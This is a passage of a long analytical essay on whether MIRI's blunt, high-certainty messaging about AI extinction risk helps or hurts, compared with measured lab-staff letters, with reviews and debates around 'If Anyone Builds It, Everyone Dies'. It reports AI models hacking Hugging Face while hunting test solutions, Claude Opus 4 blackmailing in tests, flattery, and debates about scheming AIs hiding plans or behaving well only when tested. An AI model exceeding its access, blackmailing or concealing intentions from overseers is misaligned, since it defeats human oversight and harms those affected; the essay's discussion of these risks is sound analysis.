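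The three years between the statement and the 2026 letter add to the problem, because by then lab staff had evidence from their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the letter that AI was doing more of his team's work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier, but now instructed Claude, Anthropic's model, to run his experiments.

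A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of problems in exploiting software flaws, and they had apparently concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On the day the letter came out, he said in a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development. One signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, called the breach "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Because the letter came out so soon after the breach, a blunter one might also have done well.

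### Whether measured words won the signatures

Mowshowitz believed the organisers had been about as explicit as they could be without losing important signatories. He praised them for asking only for preparation, choosing "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown", and not stating the full extent of the danger. An organiser of an unrelated petition, which asked news sites not to reveal a blogger's real name, had likewise said that more prominent people signed because the text was conservative and did not ask them to endorse everything the blogger had written.

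The best testimony from inside a lab comes from Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who called "Pacing the Frontier" the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". McCoy did not favour stopping AI, and liked the letter because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own. That reason explains why someone might sign in 2026 after ignoring earlier appeals, but it concerns the letter's request rather than its manner. Altman's complaint about the pause letter also concerned its request.

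Lab staff do sometimes sign blunt letters. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one accusing the US government of trying to divide AI companies to get them to drop their ethical limits on military work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* called its language unusually blunt for the industry. But the letter accused the government, and it's easier for staff to sign a harsh letter about someone else's conduct than one that condemns their own jobs.

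Measured wording probably helped in 2023 and 2026, mostly because it committed people to less. A polite letter demanding Yudkowsky's worldwide ban would probably have attracted few of the signatories who doubted that AI needed slowing at all, though it might have attracted Carroll.

### Whether blunt words came first

The same events also fit a view more favourable to MIRI. An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable by comparison, and the first person to voice an unpopular fear takes most of the ridicule. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. People in AI safety usually talk about the Overton window, the range of views someone can express in public without seeming like a crank. In its 2024 communications plan, MIRI says that having its measures "in play, in the Overton window" helps even if they are unpopular. Yudkowsky had similarly claimed in 2022 that discussions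 of AI safety changed in tone once he announced that everyone was going to die.

The timing is compatible with this. A chief executive who signed the 22-word statement in May 2023 could point to a far more radical position that TIME had published in March. One LessWrong user who read the essay suggested a compromise in which labs and governments would say they would support a worldwide pause if there was one, without promising to pause alone. He thought several lab leaders should be able to accept that. The employees who signed in 2026 took a fairly similar position. There is no sign that their organisers got it from him, but his proposal is an example of how a demand that looks impossible can prompt a sympathetic reader to work out a more feasible one.

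But the same user wrote that the range of acceptable opinion had already shifted noticeably in the weeks before the essay. Hendrycks did not credit Yudkowsky either. He said lab leaders had worried privately and spoke up once they could do so together, and that Hinton was among the first people he approached. None of the 70 comments that accompanied the 2026 letter on its first day names Yudkowsky or MIRI. They mention the speed of progress, competition between companies, the Hugging Face breach and Hassabis's public remarks.

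This silence is weak evidence, because an employee hoping to influence Washington has good reason not to cite a man known for proposing airstrikes. People may also have absorbed his ideas without remembering where they came from. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety testing at Meta, compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against one and wrote, "You will just lose." MIRI's defenders use almost the same comparison, though chess is an obvious example.

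An extreme voice can also harm moderates by association. After the TIME essay, the sympathetic blogger worried that opponents would dismiss all frank discussion of the danger by accusing people of wanting to bomb things. The association did not stop three lab chiefs from signing a one-sentence statement about extinction two months later, but it may have discouraged people without the rank to protect them.

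Connor Leahy and a co-author criticised moderating one's message to stay credible. They had met many people who thought it would be best to stop progress towards general AI, but who considered that impossible and asked for less. These people expected to lose influence if they stated their real view. If many lab staff reason this way, a mild letter understates how worried its signatories are, and people who speak bluntly look more isolated than they are. Hendrycks complained of that misconception in 2023 and corrected it with a mild statement that hundreds of people signed.

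Fortune (2026) offered a less flattering explanation for the changing debate, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, which makes it more plausible to others. The article was about Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the 2026 letter and whose warning of an AI apocalypse went viral in September. A cascade could start with a blunt essay or just as easily with the hacking of a company, and it could spread whether or not the claim was true.

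The demands became stronger soon after the 2026 letter. On 4 September, in a document published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. About a week later Amodei, who in July had asked only for the tools to slow down, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful systems. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that other company leaders had joined him. The mild request came before the stronger ones, the reverse of what the radical flank argument describes.

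## MIRI's written case for blunt speech, 2024 and 2025

"Pacing the Frontier" was worded so that lab employees would be willing to sign it. MIRI had explained why it would not write that way two years earlier, in its 2024 communications plan, which is the fullest statement of its reasons. Soares added to those reasons in an essay in mid-2025, and late that year Yudkowsky gave a shorter, more personal explanation of his own manner.

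### Three reasons for bluntness

MIRI chose its tone to suit the worldwide ban it wants. It wrote that politicians are used to compromise and would normally weaken such a law until it achieved very little. MIRI expects them to pass and enforce a strong enough law only once they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

MIRI rejected diplomacy partly because plenty of other organisations already practised it. According to MIRI, many people at those organisations agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, so a candid group was still needed. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, though Hendrycks gave a similar account of lab leaders in 2023. The argument also assumes that the other organisations will stay diplomatic, since nobody would be left to build coalitions if every group copied MIRI.

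MIRI also thinks audiences are numb to ordinary political speech and know when someone is manipulating them. It would rather be "direct and blunt and honest" and let people see exactly what it is.

MIRI wrote that probably the most important reason to speak bluntly was that cautious speech cannot motivate the measures it wants. A legislator who hears only that AI might help terrorists make bioweapons has grounds to support safeguards against bioweapons, but not to halt the whole field. One reader of the plan wrote that many policymakers in Washington had heard about bioweapons but had never heard a clear argument about misaligned AI taking over.

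MIRI admitted that it was fairly new to policy and very likely making some mistakes. It accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but expected to keep its reputation for straight talk. It did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, partly because it already needed more of his time and energy than he had. It hoped to find someone else to be its spokesperson.

### Lab researchers as an accepted cost

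MIRI's plan prioritizes politicians and the public over AI experts. Critics who say its manner drives lab researchers away therefore also have to show that losing those researchers harms its work with politicians.

Alienating AI researchers could weaken MIRI's case with policymakers. A senator's adviser who reads MIRI's warning will probably ask someone who builds AI whether it is true. If that person stopped reading MIRI years ago because of its tone, the adviser may hear that nobody serious believes it. MIRI hopes to reach advisers who already think carefully about risk, particularly in national security, but even they may want a second opinion on a technical claim.

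MIRI also wanted technical readers for its own benefit. It described discussions with them as important for "putting ourselves on trial". But readers who can't stand its tone leave, and those who stay are more likely to agree already or to enjoy an argument. Shah and Christiano stayed for a long time, but MIRI can't count on many critics being that patient.

Still, MIRI had little reason to think tact would have persuaded the labs. Yudkowsky had spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously, and Hobbhahn's gentler conversations rarely changed what academics worked on.

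### Whether bluntness could backfire

A reader of the plan asked why MIRI expected outspokenness to work better than the caution that political experts recommend. MIRI replied in the comments that most people recognise political speech and automatically discount it, so a different way of talking might get through. The reader objected that those experts presumably know this too and still advise caution. Someone else from MIRI argued that slowly building credibility and connections suits some situations, but that AI risk is different because it seems to need unusually fast action by several countries. The reader answered that MIRI had mostly considered the danger of being ignored and had said much less about the danger of doing harm, for instance by causing a backlash or turning AI safety into a partisan issue.

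The reader traced part of this disagreement to the size of the risk. Someone who expects disaster has little to lose from a gamble, while someone who expects humanity to survive has a lot to lose. Suppose a blunt campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding, which would halve the risk of extinction, and a 90% chance of causing a backlash that halves humanity's chance of survival. The expected change in the chance of survival, in percentage points, would be:

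- for someone who puts the risk at 95%: 0.1 × 47.5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = +2.5
- for someone who puts the risk at 20%: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 40 = −35

These figures are invented, and a real backlash would probably be milder. But a lab researcher who shares Christiano's estimate could reasonably think MIRI reckless, even if the researcher and MIRI agreed about how audiences would react. MIRI's defence of its tone therefore depends partly on whether its near-certainty is justified.

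### How unvarnished the message is

Other critics asked whether "kill everyone" was the plain truth. One, who thought an AI takeover would probably leave survivors, suggested saying that AIs might violently take over the world. The communications manager replied that this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans band together and overthrow the robots. The manager wanted to convey a total loss of control, and did not think it useful "to spend weirdness points" (an audience's limited patience for strange ideas) on explaining that an AI might keep scans of human brains to sell to aliens.

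Another reader pointed out that MIRI claimed to reject this same advice. In the plan, MIRI had described people urging it to protect its credibility by not being weird. The reader thought someone honest and direct would not withhold information just because the audience might reason badly about it.

The charge is partly fair, because MIRI does choose its words for effect. But leaving out a complication that it considers unlikely is different from hiding its main conclusion. Commenters discussed a test for this, whether listeners who later learned the full story would be surprised by the omission. People who hear that AI will kill everyone would probably not feel misled about the danger if they later learned that AI might store a few brain scans, but they might if they learned that MIRI expected a large part of humanity to live.

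The critic who had raised the problem also warned that reasonable people who hear that AI will kill literally everyone will ask whether it's true, and that potential allies will have to distance themselves from MIRI if it doesn't answer the best objections. MIRI could lose lab researchers this way no matter how politely it made the claim.

Seth Herd, who had criticised MIRI's certainty before, wanted it to tell the public how widely experts disagree. He thought that would be enough, since nobody should build a smarter species while experts are split on whether it's safe. A MIRI staff member, not speaking for the institute, answered that saying "we're really not sure" would be dishonest when its leaders are sure. Herd replied that by "we" he meant humanity, and that reporting the range of expert opinion is just as honest as reporting your own. His version is as plain as MIRI's, but it can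 alarm people who don't accept an estimate above 90%. Soares used a similar argument in 2026, when he compared AI to a bridge that engineers disagreed about.

### Soares's case for courage

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people to say what they really believe about AI, "loudly and often". He argued that listeners pick up on social cues, so they tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He also thought that worried people could speak with more authority than they usually do, since Nobel laureates, lab heads and the field's most cited researchers had all said there was a real problem.

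In the comments, he approved of telling someone that AI "is your most likely cause of death", if that is what you think. He would also count it as courageous for people at an AI company to say that ideally every such company should shut down, but that they are building superintelligence anyway because they expect to do it better than others would. He thought building it was perhaps a bit cowardly, but not the statement. His examples of cowardice included talking about terrorists and bioweapons when your main worry is superintelligence, and asking people to care about even a very small chance of disaster when you think the chance is substantial.

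One reader noticed that in the sentences Soares approved of, speakers mostly said what they themselves thought, which left listeners free to disagree. In the others, speakers pressed listeners to agree, using phrases such as "we can all agree".

In a footnote to the LessWrong version of his essay, Soares wrote that courage is "not about being impolite". He suggested telling a senator what you believe, adding that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offering to work together where your interests overlap. MIRI's copy lacks the footnote, so he may have added it later. In both versions, he explained that by cowardice he meant the content of what people say, and he acknowledged that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash.

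The advice doesn't require near-certainty either. One commenter disagreed with Soares on many subjects and did not believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but strongly agreed with him about shame. The commenter held the "obvious and sensible" position that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and society should do more about it.

### The evidence for courage

Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe people "completely off the map", and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had underestimated the official. But the story doesn't show that listeners copy a speaker's shame, because the official took the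 danger seriously despite the guests' timidity.

Soares's other main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he and Yudkowsky had written bluntly. He said they approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also did well with people they could reach through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. Few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

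Only that last response bears on lab researchers, and it is ambiguous because they may have disliked the book's tone, disagreed with its argument or worried about what their employers would think. The praise is also a selected sample, because people who dislike a book usually decline to write a blurb. For this reason, the person who picked the essay out for LessWrong's readers found its argument only moderately convincing, and wanted proper research into which kinds of rhetoric work on which audiences. Another commenter said that the endorsements would have been surprising even if MIRI had cherry-picked them as much as possible, because "You usually just can't find cherries like those." That supports the claim that a blunt book can impress prominent people, but it doesn't show that a milder book would have impressed fewer of them.

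Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares found this understandable, since people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He conceded that the bill's failure fitted both his explanation and the drafter's.

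A critic in the comments, apparently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass and asked whom it would have won over. Soares recalled that he had also expected a stronger bill to be less likely to pass, but had thought it would do more for the public conversation.

Shlegeris also doubted Soares's explanation of why some people sound unsure in front of officials. Soares suspected that spending years arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% makes people forget that they are quite confident the race to superintelligence is reckless. Shlegeris was "pretty skeptical that this is a big effect", and said he knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for this reason. Someone else replied that speaking with conviction is very difficult when the stakes feel high, and that few people do it consistently.

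Shlegeris also thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they feel less free to disagree that it's obvious and ask for reasons. He recommended stating concerns plainly and making clear which ones might surprise people. Turner and others had complained in 2023 about MIRI's habit of treating such beliefs as obvious. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe, and said he did not want anyone to condescend or pretend that something was obvious.

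Some people sound uncertain because they are, and they would be less candid if they spoke as confidently as Soares does. One commenter, who put the risk closer to 25%, could not honestly tell officials that the race was ridiculous and should stop, because the commenter thought a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures worse. The commenter compared this to leftists in Iran who said the Shah's regime should end, and were right in a sense, but had not considered how much depended on what replaced it.

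One of two readers with relevant experience had spent about a year at PauseAI, expecting that people who joined over other worries would later come to worry about extinction. But PauseAI got no uptake when it reached out to a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, and its campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. This reader now wanted extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did. That is hard to reconcile with the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction was the weakest theme, but choosing a favourite message in a survey is much easier than joining a campaign.

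The other reader had helped write a report, mostly in 2023, and had met strong resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI". By 2025 the reader found whole government offices ready to discuss them. Soares's critic thought attitudes had changed almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and he partly credited the change to people who had spoken bluntly since then.

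### Calling lab staff evil

One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* wanted to go further. He argued that people who believe AI companies are endangering everyone's children should have the courage to call those companies' staff evil, including those who work on safety, and to shame and ostracise them until they blow the whistle. Other readers then debated whether Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, had been evil or merely a careerist, and one of them compared lab staff's careerism to his.

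Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called such comparisons to Nazis abhorrent. The Holocaust had wiped out much of his extended family. He wrote that the thread did not motivate him to interact with people who held such positions, and he doubted that stigma would work. But he also said that he took the risk from AI very seriously, was open to talking with people with different opinions, and had preordered MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

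MIRI's leaders had not made the comparison. Soares, who moderated the comments, asked people to avoid the question of whether lab staff are evil, but he thought it was on topic to ask whether someone who privately considers the work evil lacks courage if they don't say so.

Another lab employee, Drake, works on making Anthropic's models more capable. He believed this work reduced the danger overall, but thought there was about a 25% chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. He accepted moral criticism of specific acts, such as companies breaking their commitments, but thought that calling the staff evil would seem disingenuous to anyone who met them.

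One of the people who rejected the word "evil" preferred to say that lab staff are most likely committing a great atrocity. This judges what they are doing without judging their character, but most of them would still find it rude. Similarly, if MIRI is right, people at the labs are helping to kill everyone, and some of them will take offence at hearing this however kindly MIRI puts it.

### Yudkowsky on his own tone

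Late in 2025 a LessWrong user who admired Yudkowsky's writing and was deciding whether to donate to MIRI asked whether there was any good reason to think his abrasive comments helped. "Death with Dignity" had discouraged the user at first, but after seeing it help others, the user came to think it did more good than harm. The user found the insults harder to explain. When the user recommended MIRI's book, people's opinion of Yudkowsky affected whether they would read it.

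The user's main example came from a forum for effective altruists. Somebody asked whether people deserved credit for posting in 2025 that they expected powerful AI within thirty years. Yudkowsky replied that this only showed they were smarter than a potted plant. The user remembered the remark as a direct insult to people who had changed their forecasts after ChatGPT. Yudkowsky objected to the misquotation and suggested asking an AI model to explain the difference, which the user also found insulting.

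Yudkowsky wrote that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working". He said being less polite might not work either, but it took less time. The main plan was for other people to talk to audiences who minded his manner, and he saw a plausible benefit in having one person say things straight. He was also tired, and said that if he had to be polite he would "just stop talking instead". Another user urged him to try to change because MIRI's work now depended so much on communication. He answered that he had already tried when he was younger and less tired, and had no reason to expect the thirteenth attempt to go better.

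A defender agreed that people had mostly ignored his earlier, more hopeful writing and had engaged more since he became harsher. But he became harsher in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and AI would have attracted more attention after that whatever his tone. Ngo and Shah had also argued with him at length before then.

The user accepted the point about the burning house, having met enough people whom the stronger rhetoric had helped. But in the user's view, it did not explain the times when Yudkowsky used a comment to raise his own status or lower someone else's. Another commenter said that many people become irritable online, but that Yudkowsky differed from other prominent writers in the field because he "insults his allies", meaning effective altruists, who had funded MIRI and cared about the same danger. Others replied that Yudkowsky does not regard effective altruists as good allies.

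A few people defended the rudeness itself. One said it punishes readers who waste a writer's time or deliberately misunderstand him, and so encourages people to respond to what he wrote. Another thought some conduct deserves public contempt, such as a car salesman cheating desperate customers. Contempt might be the right response to fraud, but the person who asked about forecasts had probably just misread the question. Punishing mistakes like that also deters sincere critics, as it did the self-described layperson who decided in 2022 never to post on LessWrong.

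Turner, who had complained about Soares, wrote in the comments on the 2024 plan that Yudkowsky had impatiently interrupted a researcher named Quintin Pope in summer 2022. Pope was explaining a paper on where language models store facts, and Yudkowsky asked why it mattered that the facts were in the attention layers. The paper had found them in a different part of the network, and Turner saw no sign that Yudkowsky noticed his mistake. One reader thought it absurd to make so much of a quick wrong guess. Another replied that people reason better together, and that interrupting makes both sides less likely to reach the right answer. The mistake was small, but technical critics could correct mistakes of this kind if Yudkowsky let them finish.

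### Probability, plain words and insults

MIRI and its defenders often treat three kinds of behaviour as one: giving a high probability of extinction, refusing to use euphemisms, and being rude. People can do any of these without the others. One reader of Soares's essay complained that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, uses mild phrases such as "it could move against humans". Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can say plainly that there is a one in ten chance of everybody dying. One commenter on Yudkowsky's manner said that MIRI's book, which makes its most extreme claim in its title, doesn't snap at anyone.

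| MIRI's argument | High probability | Plain words | Rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports what its leaders believe | Supports it | Supports them | No support |
| Other groups are already diplomatic | No support | Supports them | No support |
| Audiences detect manipulation | Only if the speaker believes it | Supports them | Weak support |
| Only the full message can motivate drastic measures | Partial support | Supports them | No support |
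| Listeners copy a speaker's shame | No support | Supports them | No support |
| Politeness was tried and failed | No support | Partial support | Some support |

The need to detect manipulation is a weak argument for rudeness. An insult can make a speaker seem sincere, as Yudkowsky's manner did to one reader in 2022, but polite people can seem sincere too. Soares's advice to the senator's visitor would pass the same test for manipulation.

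The need for drastic measures only partly supports a high probability of disaster, because people can want a ban without being nearly certain that disaster will come. One commenter on MIRI's plan asked a critic who put the risk below 20% why that wasn't enough to make him want to stop. The critic answered that he expected AI to save and improve many lives, and doubted that a pause would make it much safer. MIRI would have to answer those two points to win him over, and repeating its estimate more forcefully would not be enough.

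The best argument for rudeness is that politeness failed, but even that is weak. Polite warnings may have failed because listeners disagreed, had too much to lose or thought superhuman AI was far away, and insults address none of these reasons. Yudkowsky's tiredness is a good reason for him to write less carefully or to leave the talking to others, as MIRI already planned, but it gives other people no reason to copy his manner.

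## The 2025 book and the 2026 dispute with Anthropic over tone

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, is as certain and plain-spoken as MIRI's earlier writing but much less rude. Its reception therefore gives some idea of how much the rudeness had discouraged lab researchers from engaging. If contempt was the main reason they stayed away, they should have been more receptive to the book than to the posts of 2022. The comparison is rough, because AI had improved a great deal in three years and the book was written for the general public.

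### A politer book with the same conclusion

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky called his own points rants and most of his field unproductive. In the book, he and Soares rely on parables and a long story about a fictional AI named Sable. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but also less coherent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he often finds the two men's writing about AI annoying to read, but that he really enjoyed listening to the book.

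Other readers still disliked the style. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book "a chore to read" when it should have been a wake-up call. One academic who tried to engage with the argument complained that the parables made this hard. These readers were bored or confused rather than insulted.

The authors were no less certain than before. The book's title is unqualified, but in the text they often specify that they mean an AI built with techniques like today's. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* states the claim with that condition, and he would still add "probably" before "dies". In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, his collection of early responses, he reports that the authors put the chance of survival at about 0.5% to 2%. That is a stronger claim than the "upward of 90%" in MIRI's briefing.

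They also asked for as much as before. They called for a worldwide halt and suggested that international monitoring might begin with anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Eight such chips cost roughly $240,000 at the mid-2025 price of about $30,000 each.

### A review from inside OpenAI

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI alignment researcher who had objected to comparisons between lab staff and Nazis, published *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* about two weeks after the book came out. He enjoyed the book, found most of the writing clear, and liked its honesty. He wrote that people who expect AI to kill everyone may be tempted to hide this and push for regulation on some other pretext, and he appreciated that Yudkowsky and Soares had not done so. MIRI had given much the same reason for speaking bluntly.

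He objected only to the content. He thought the authors saw AI in "binary" terms, whereas he expected it to change continuously. In the book, they say the central difficulty is the gap between "before" and "after" an AI becomes able to kill everyone, because engineers can test their methods only before that point. Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" in 2022.

Barak saw no evidence for such a sharp divide. AI had improved steadily so far, and he thought different skills would pass the human level at different times. He expected each generation of AI to do somewhat more important work than the last, so failures would grow in steps and people could learn from them. He also expected people to have AI to help defend themselves. He rejected the book's distinction between machines that engineers craft and AIs that they merely grow. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, he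 pointed out, and its makers can still shape it.

He thought self-improvement was the only plausible route to a sudden jump, and that even this would take time. If a model takes eight months to train, its successor four, the next two, and so on, the whole series takes 16 months, which is fast but leaves time to notice. When he wrote, he saw no sign that AI was heading that way. By July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, which weakened this reason for calm.

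The comments on Barak's review were mostly courteous and technical. One reader quoted a thought experiment from MIRI's online supplement to the book, about testing a co-worker, Bob, before making him dictator of a country. Bob could play dictator of a town first, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour would prove little. Barak answered that in reality there would be many Bobs, who would start as interns and rise to run a town and then a province. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thought humanity might well fail, but that it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

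A commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, explained how researchers might run out of chances to learn. If AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their plans, but can take over only at a much higher level, researchers could catch and study only the AIs below the first level. Just below that level, researchers would have trouble telling whether a new training method had stopped an AI from scheming or had taught it to hide better. Barak agreed that scheming was among the hardest problems to study, but still expected to learn something useful from current models.

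A researcher who had worked with Barak on a paper about scheming disagreed with him too. The researcher expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models got better at recognising tests, and thought companies would mistake this for progress. Someone else said that failures were already growing and that labs were only patching them one at a time. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was the kind of visible, limited failure that Barak had predicted, but it can't show whether an AI able to take over would also give itself away.

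Barak's review is good evidence that a lab researcher can reject MIRI's argument without objecting to its manner. But he had preordered the book and had earlier argued with people whose views he found abhorrent, so his reaction is weak evidence of how less patient colleagues would respond. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, also separated the argument from its manner. He endorsed the book as a clear account of why the current path is dangerous, and said he disagreed strongly with Yudkowsky for reasons he called "subtle and not obvious".

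### Whether any evidence would count

Barak also called the authors' view "anti empirical". He had the impression that no progress on alignment would change their minds, since they could dismiss all of it as evidence from before the gap.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) pressed this complaint much harder. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI. This is Matthew Barnett, not the Peter Barnett who worked with Soares. They wanted a theory that also predicted something about weaker systems, and argued that without such a theory the book's thesis was "functionally unfalsifiable". They did not demand an example of a murderous superintelligence.

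In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence that AIs have "alien drives". Their examples include Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, the chatbot Grok praising Hitler, and ChatGPT becoming a flatterer after an update. Barnett and colleagues replied that people also blackmail, flatter and admire Hitler, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They argued that suspecting a friendly AI of only pretending is like suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without specific evidence.

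The point about the list is good, but human-like motives are not very reassuring. One reader of their essay noted that a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too. The cookie comparison is also weaker than it looks. We trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about people and because a poisoner would probably get caught, and neither reason would apply to an AI that could defeat everyone.

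In the same supplement, MIRI answers the general complaint by saying that nature is sometimes unfair and that it may be impossible to test under the conditions that matter. Designers of space probes face this problem and sometimes succeed on the first try because they understand their machines very well, but AI researchers lack that understanding. Simulations would help only if researchers already had a good theory of how an AI's mind changes as it grows more capable, and the first real test of that theory would come when the AI had a chance to betray them.

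This explains why nobody can safely test the final claim, but not what today's models would be doing differently if MIRI were wrong. When Barak asked what evidence would change the pessimists' expectations, one commenter named near-zero failure on safety tests within a model's abilities and a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. The commenter added that neither would probably change his overall view, which is roughly what Barak had suspected.

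MIRI can fairly say that it never dismissed research on current systems altogether. MIRI researcher Max Harms replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. According to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Harms explained that people will learn a lot from today's AI, but not nearly enough. Yudkowsky had said the same in "AGI Ruin". Critics keep missing this distinction, perhaps because the difference between learning nothing and learning too little hardly matters to someone whose research MIRI considers inadequate.

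### Allies who objected to the certainty

Zach Robinson sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, and runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. He is not a lab researcher, but his response to the book came close to a complaint about tone. He thanked the authors for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, then said it was unhelpful to present doom as a foregone conclusion. As Mowshowitz recounts, he also warned that such confidence gets people dismissed and distracts from other serious risks. Mowshowitz thought Robinson had misread a conditional claim as a prediction, and that his thread sounded like corporate prose.

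MIRI's staff misread their critics too. The philosopher Will MacAskill praised the authors for saying what they believe, but thought their arguments were poor and their proposed ban a distraction. In *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Bensinger described MacAskill as fairly relaxed about the danger and in favour of racing ahead. MacAskill denied this. Shlegeris, who knew MacAskill's views, thought the description was a ridiculous straw man and asked Bensinger privately how he had arrived at it.

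Bensinger later published their conversation. MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger said the line had not stood out to him. He had taken it for politeness from someone who might put the risk at one in 10,000. Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill's real figure was about 5%. He said people at MIRI often make this mistake, hearing a plan that guarantees success when someone tells them that things will probably turn out fine because of some feature of the world.

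In 2022, Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky could describe his opponents' views accurately, and this exchange suggests that Yudkowsky was not the only one with this problem. It also gives lab researchers a reason to avoid MIRI that has little to do with rudeness, because arguing with someone who keeps answering a position you don't hold is tiring even when they are pleasant.

Shlegeris also criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for building the book around the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He thought they failed to justify it, and that much weaker claims would support most of what they wanted governments to do. Bensinger agreed that the weaker claims mattered more. He cared far more about whether people supported monitoring chips and having the option to slow down than about whether they put the risk at 20–50% or higher. He therefore wished that MacAskill, whose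 review had reached over 100,000 people, had mentioned where he agreed with MIRI. That was reasonable, but the same reasoning suggests that MIRI should have given the weaker claims more prominence itself.

### Amodei on "doomerism"

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He began with rules for discussing them, the first of which was to avoid "doomerism". By this he meant believing that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and more generally thinking about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way".

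He thought, without naming anyone, that some of the least sensible people had become prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He said this had made a backlash inevitable. The subject became polarised, he said, and by 2025 politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities, although the danger was closer than before.

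Amodei also disagreed with the pessimists about the danger itself. He thought they had mistaken a vague argument with hidden assumptions for proof that AI would seek power. He wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often such neat stories turn out wrong. In his company's experience, models pick up a range of human-like personalities from their training text and do not pursue one narrow goal.

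In the rest of the essay, Amodei warned that AI better than Nobel laureates at most subjects could be one or two years away. He compared it to a country of 50 million geniuses appearing overnight, and said a competent official might call that the most serious threat to national security in a century. He listed several ways a strange or unstable AI might decide to exterminate humanity. But he thought humanity's odds were good if people acted carefully, and wanted limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones.

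### MIRI's counter-charge

Harlan Stewart, who works on MIRI's communications, responded in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, speaking for himself. He welcomed the essay's main message that AI is very dangerous and getting more powerful, but objected to the word "inevitable". He said that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would be relaxing instead of trying to prevent it. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at 60–90%, and settled on 75% when pressed. He put it at over 90% if superintelligence were built with current techniques, and most of his hope was that nobody would build it.

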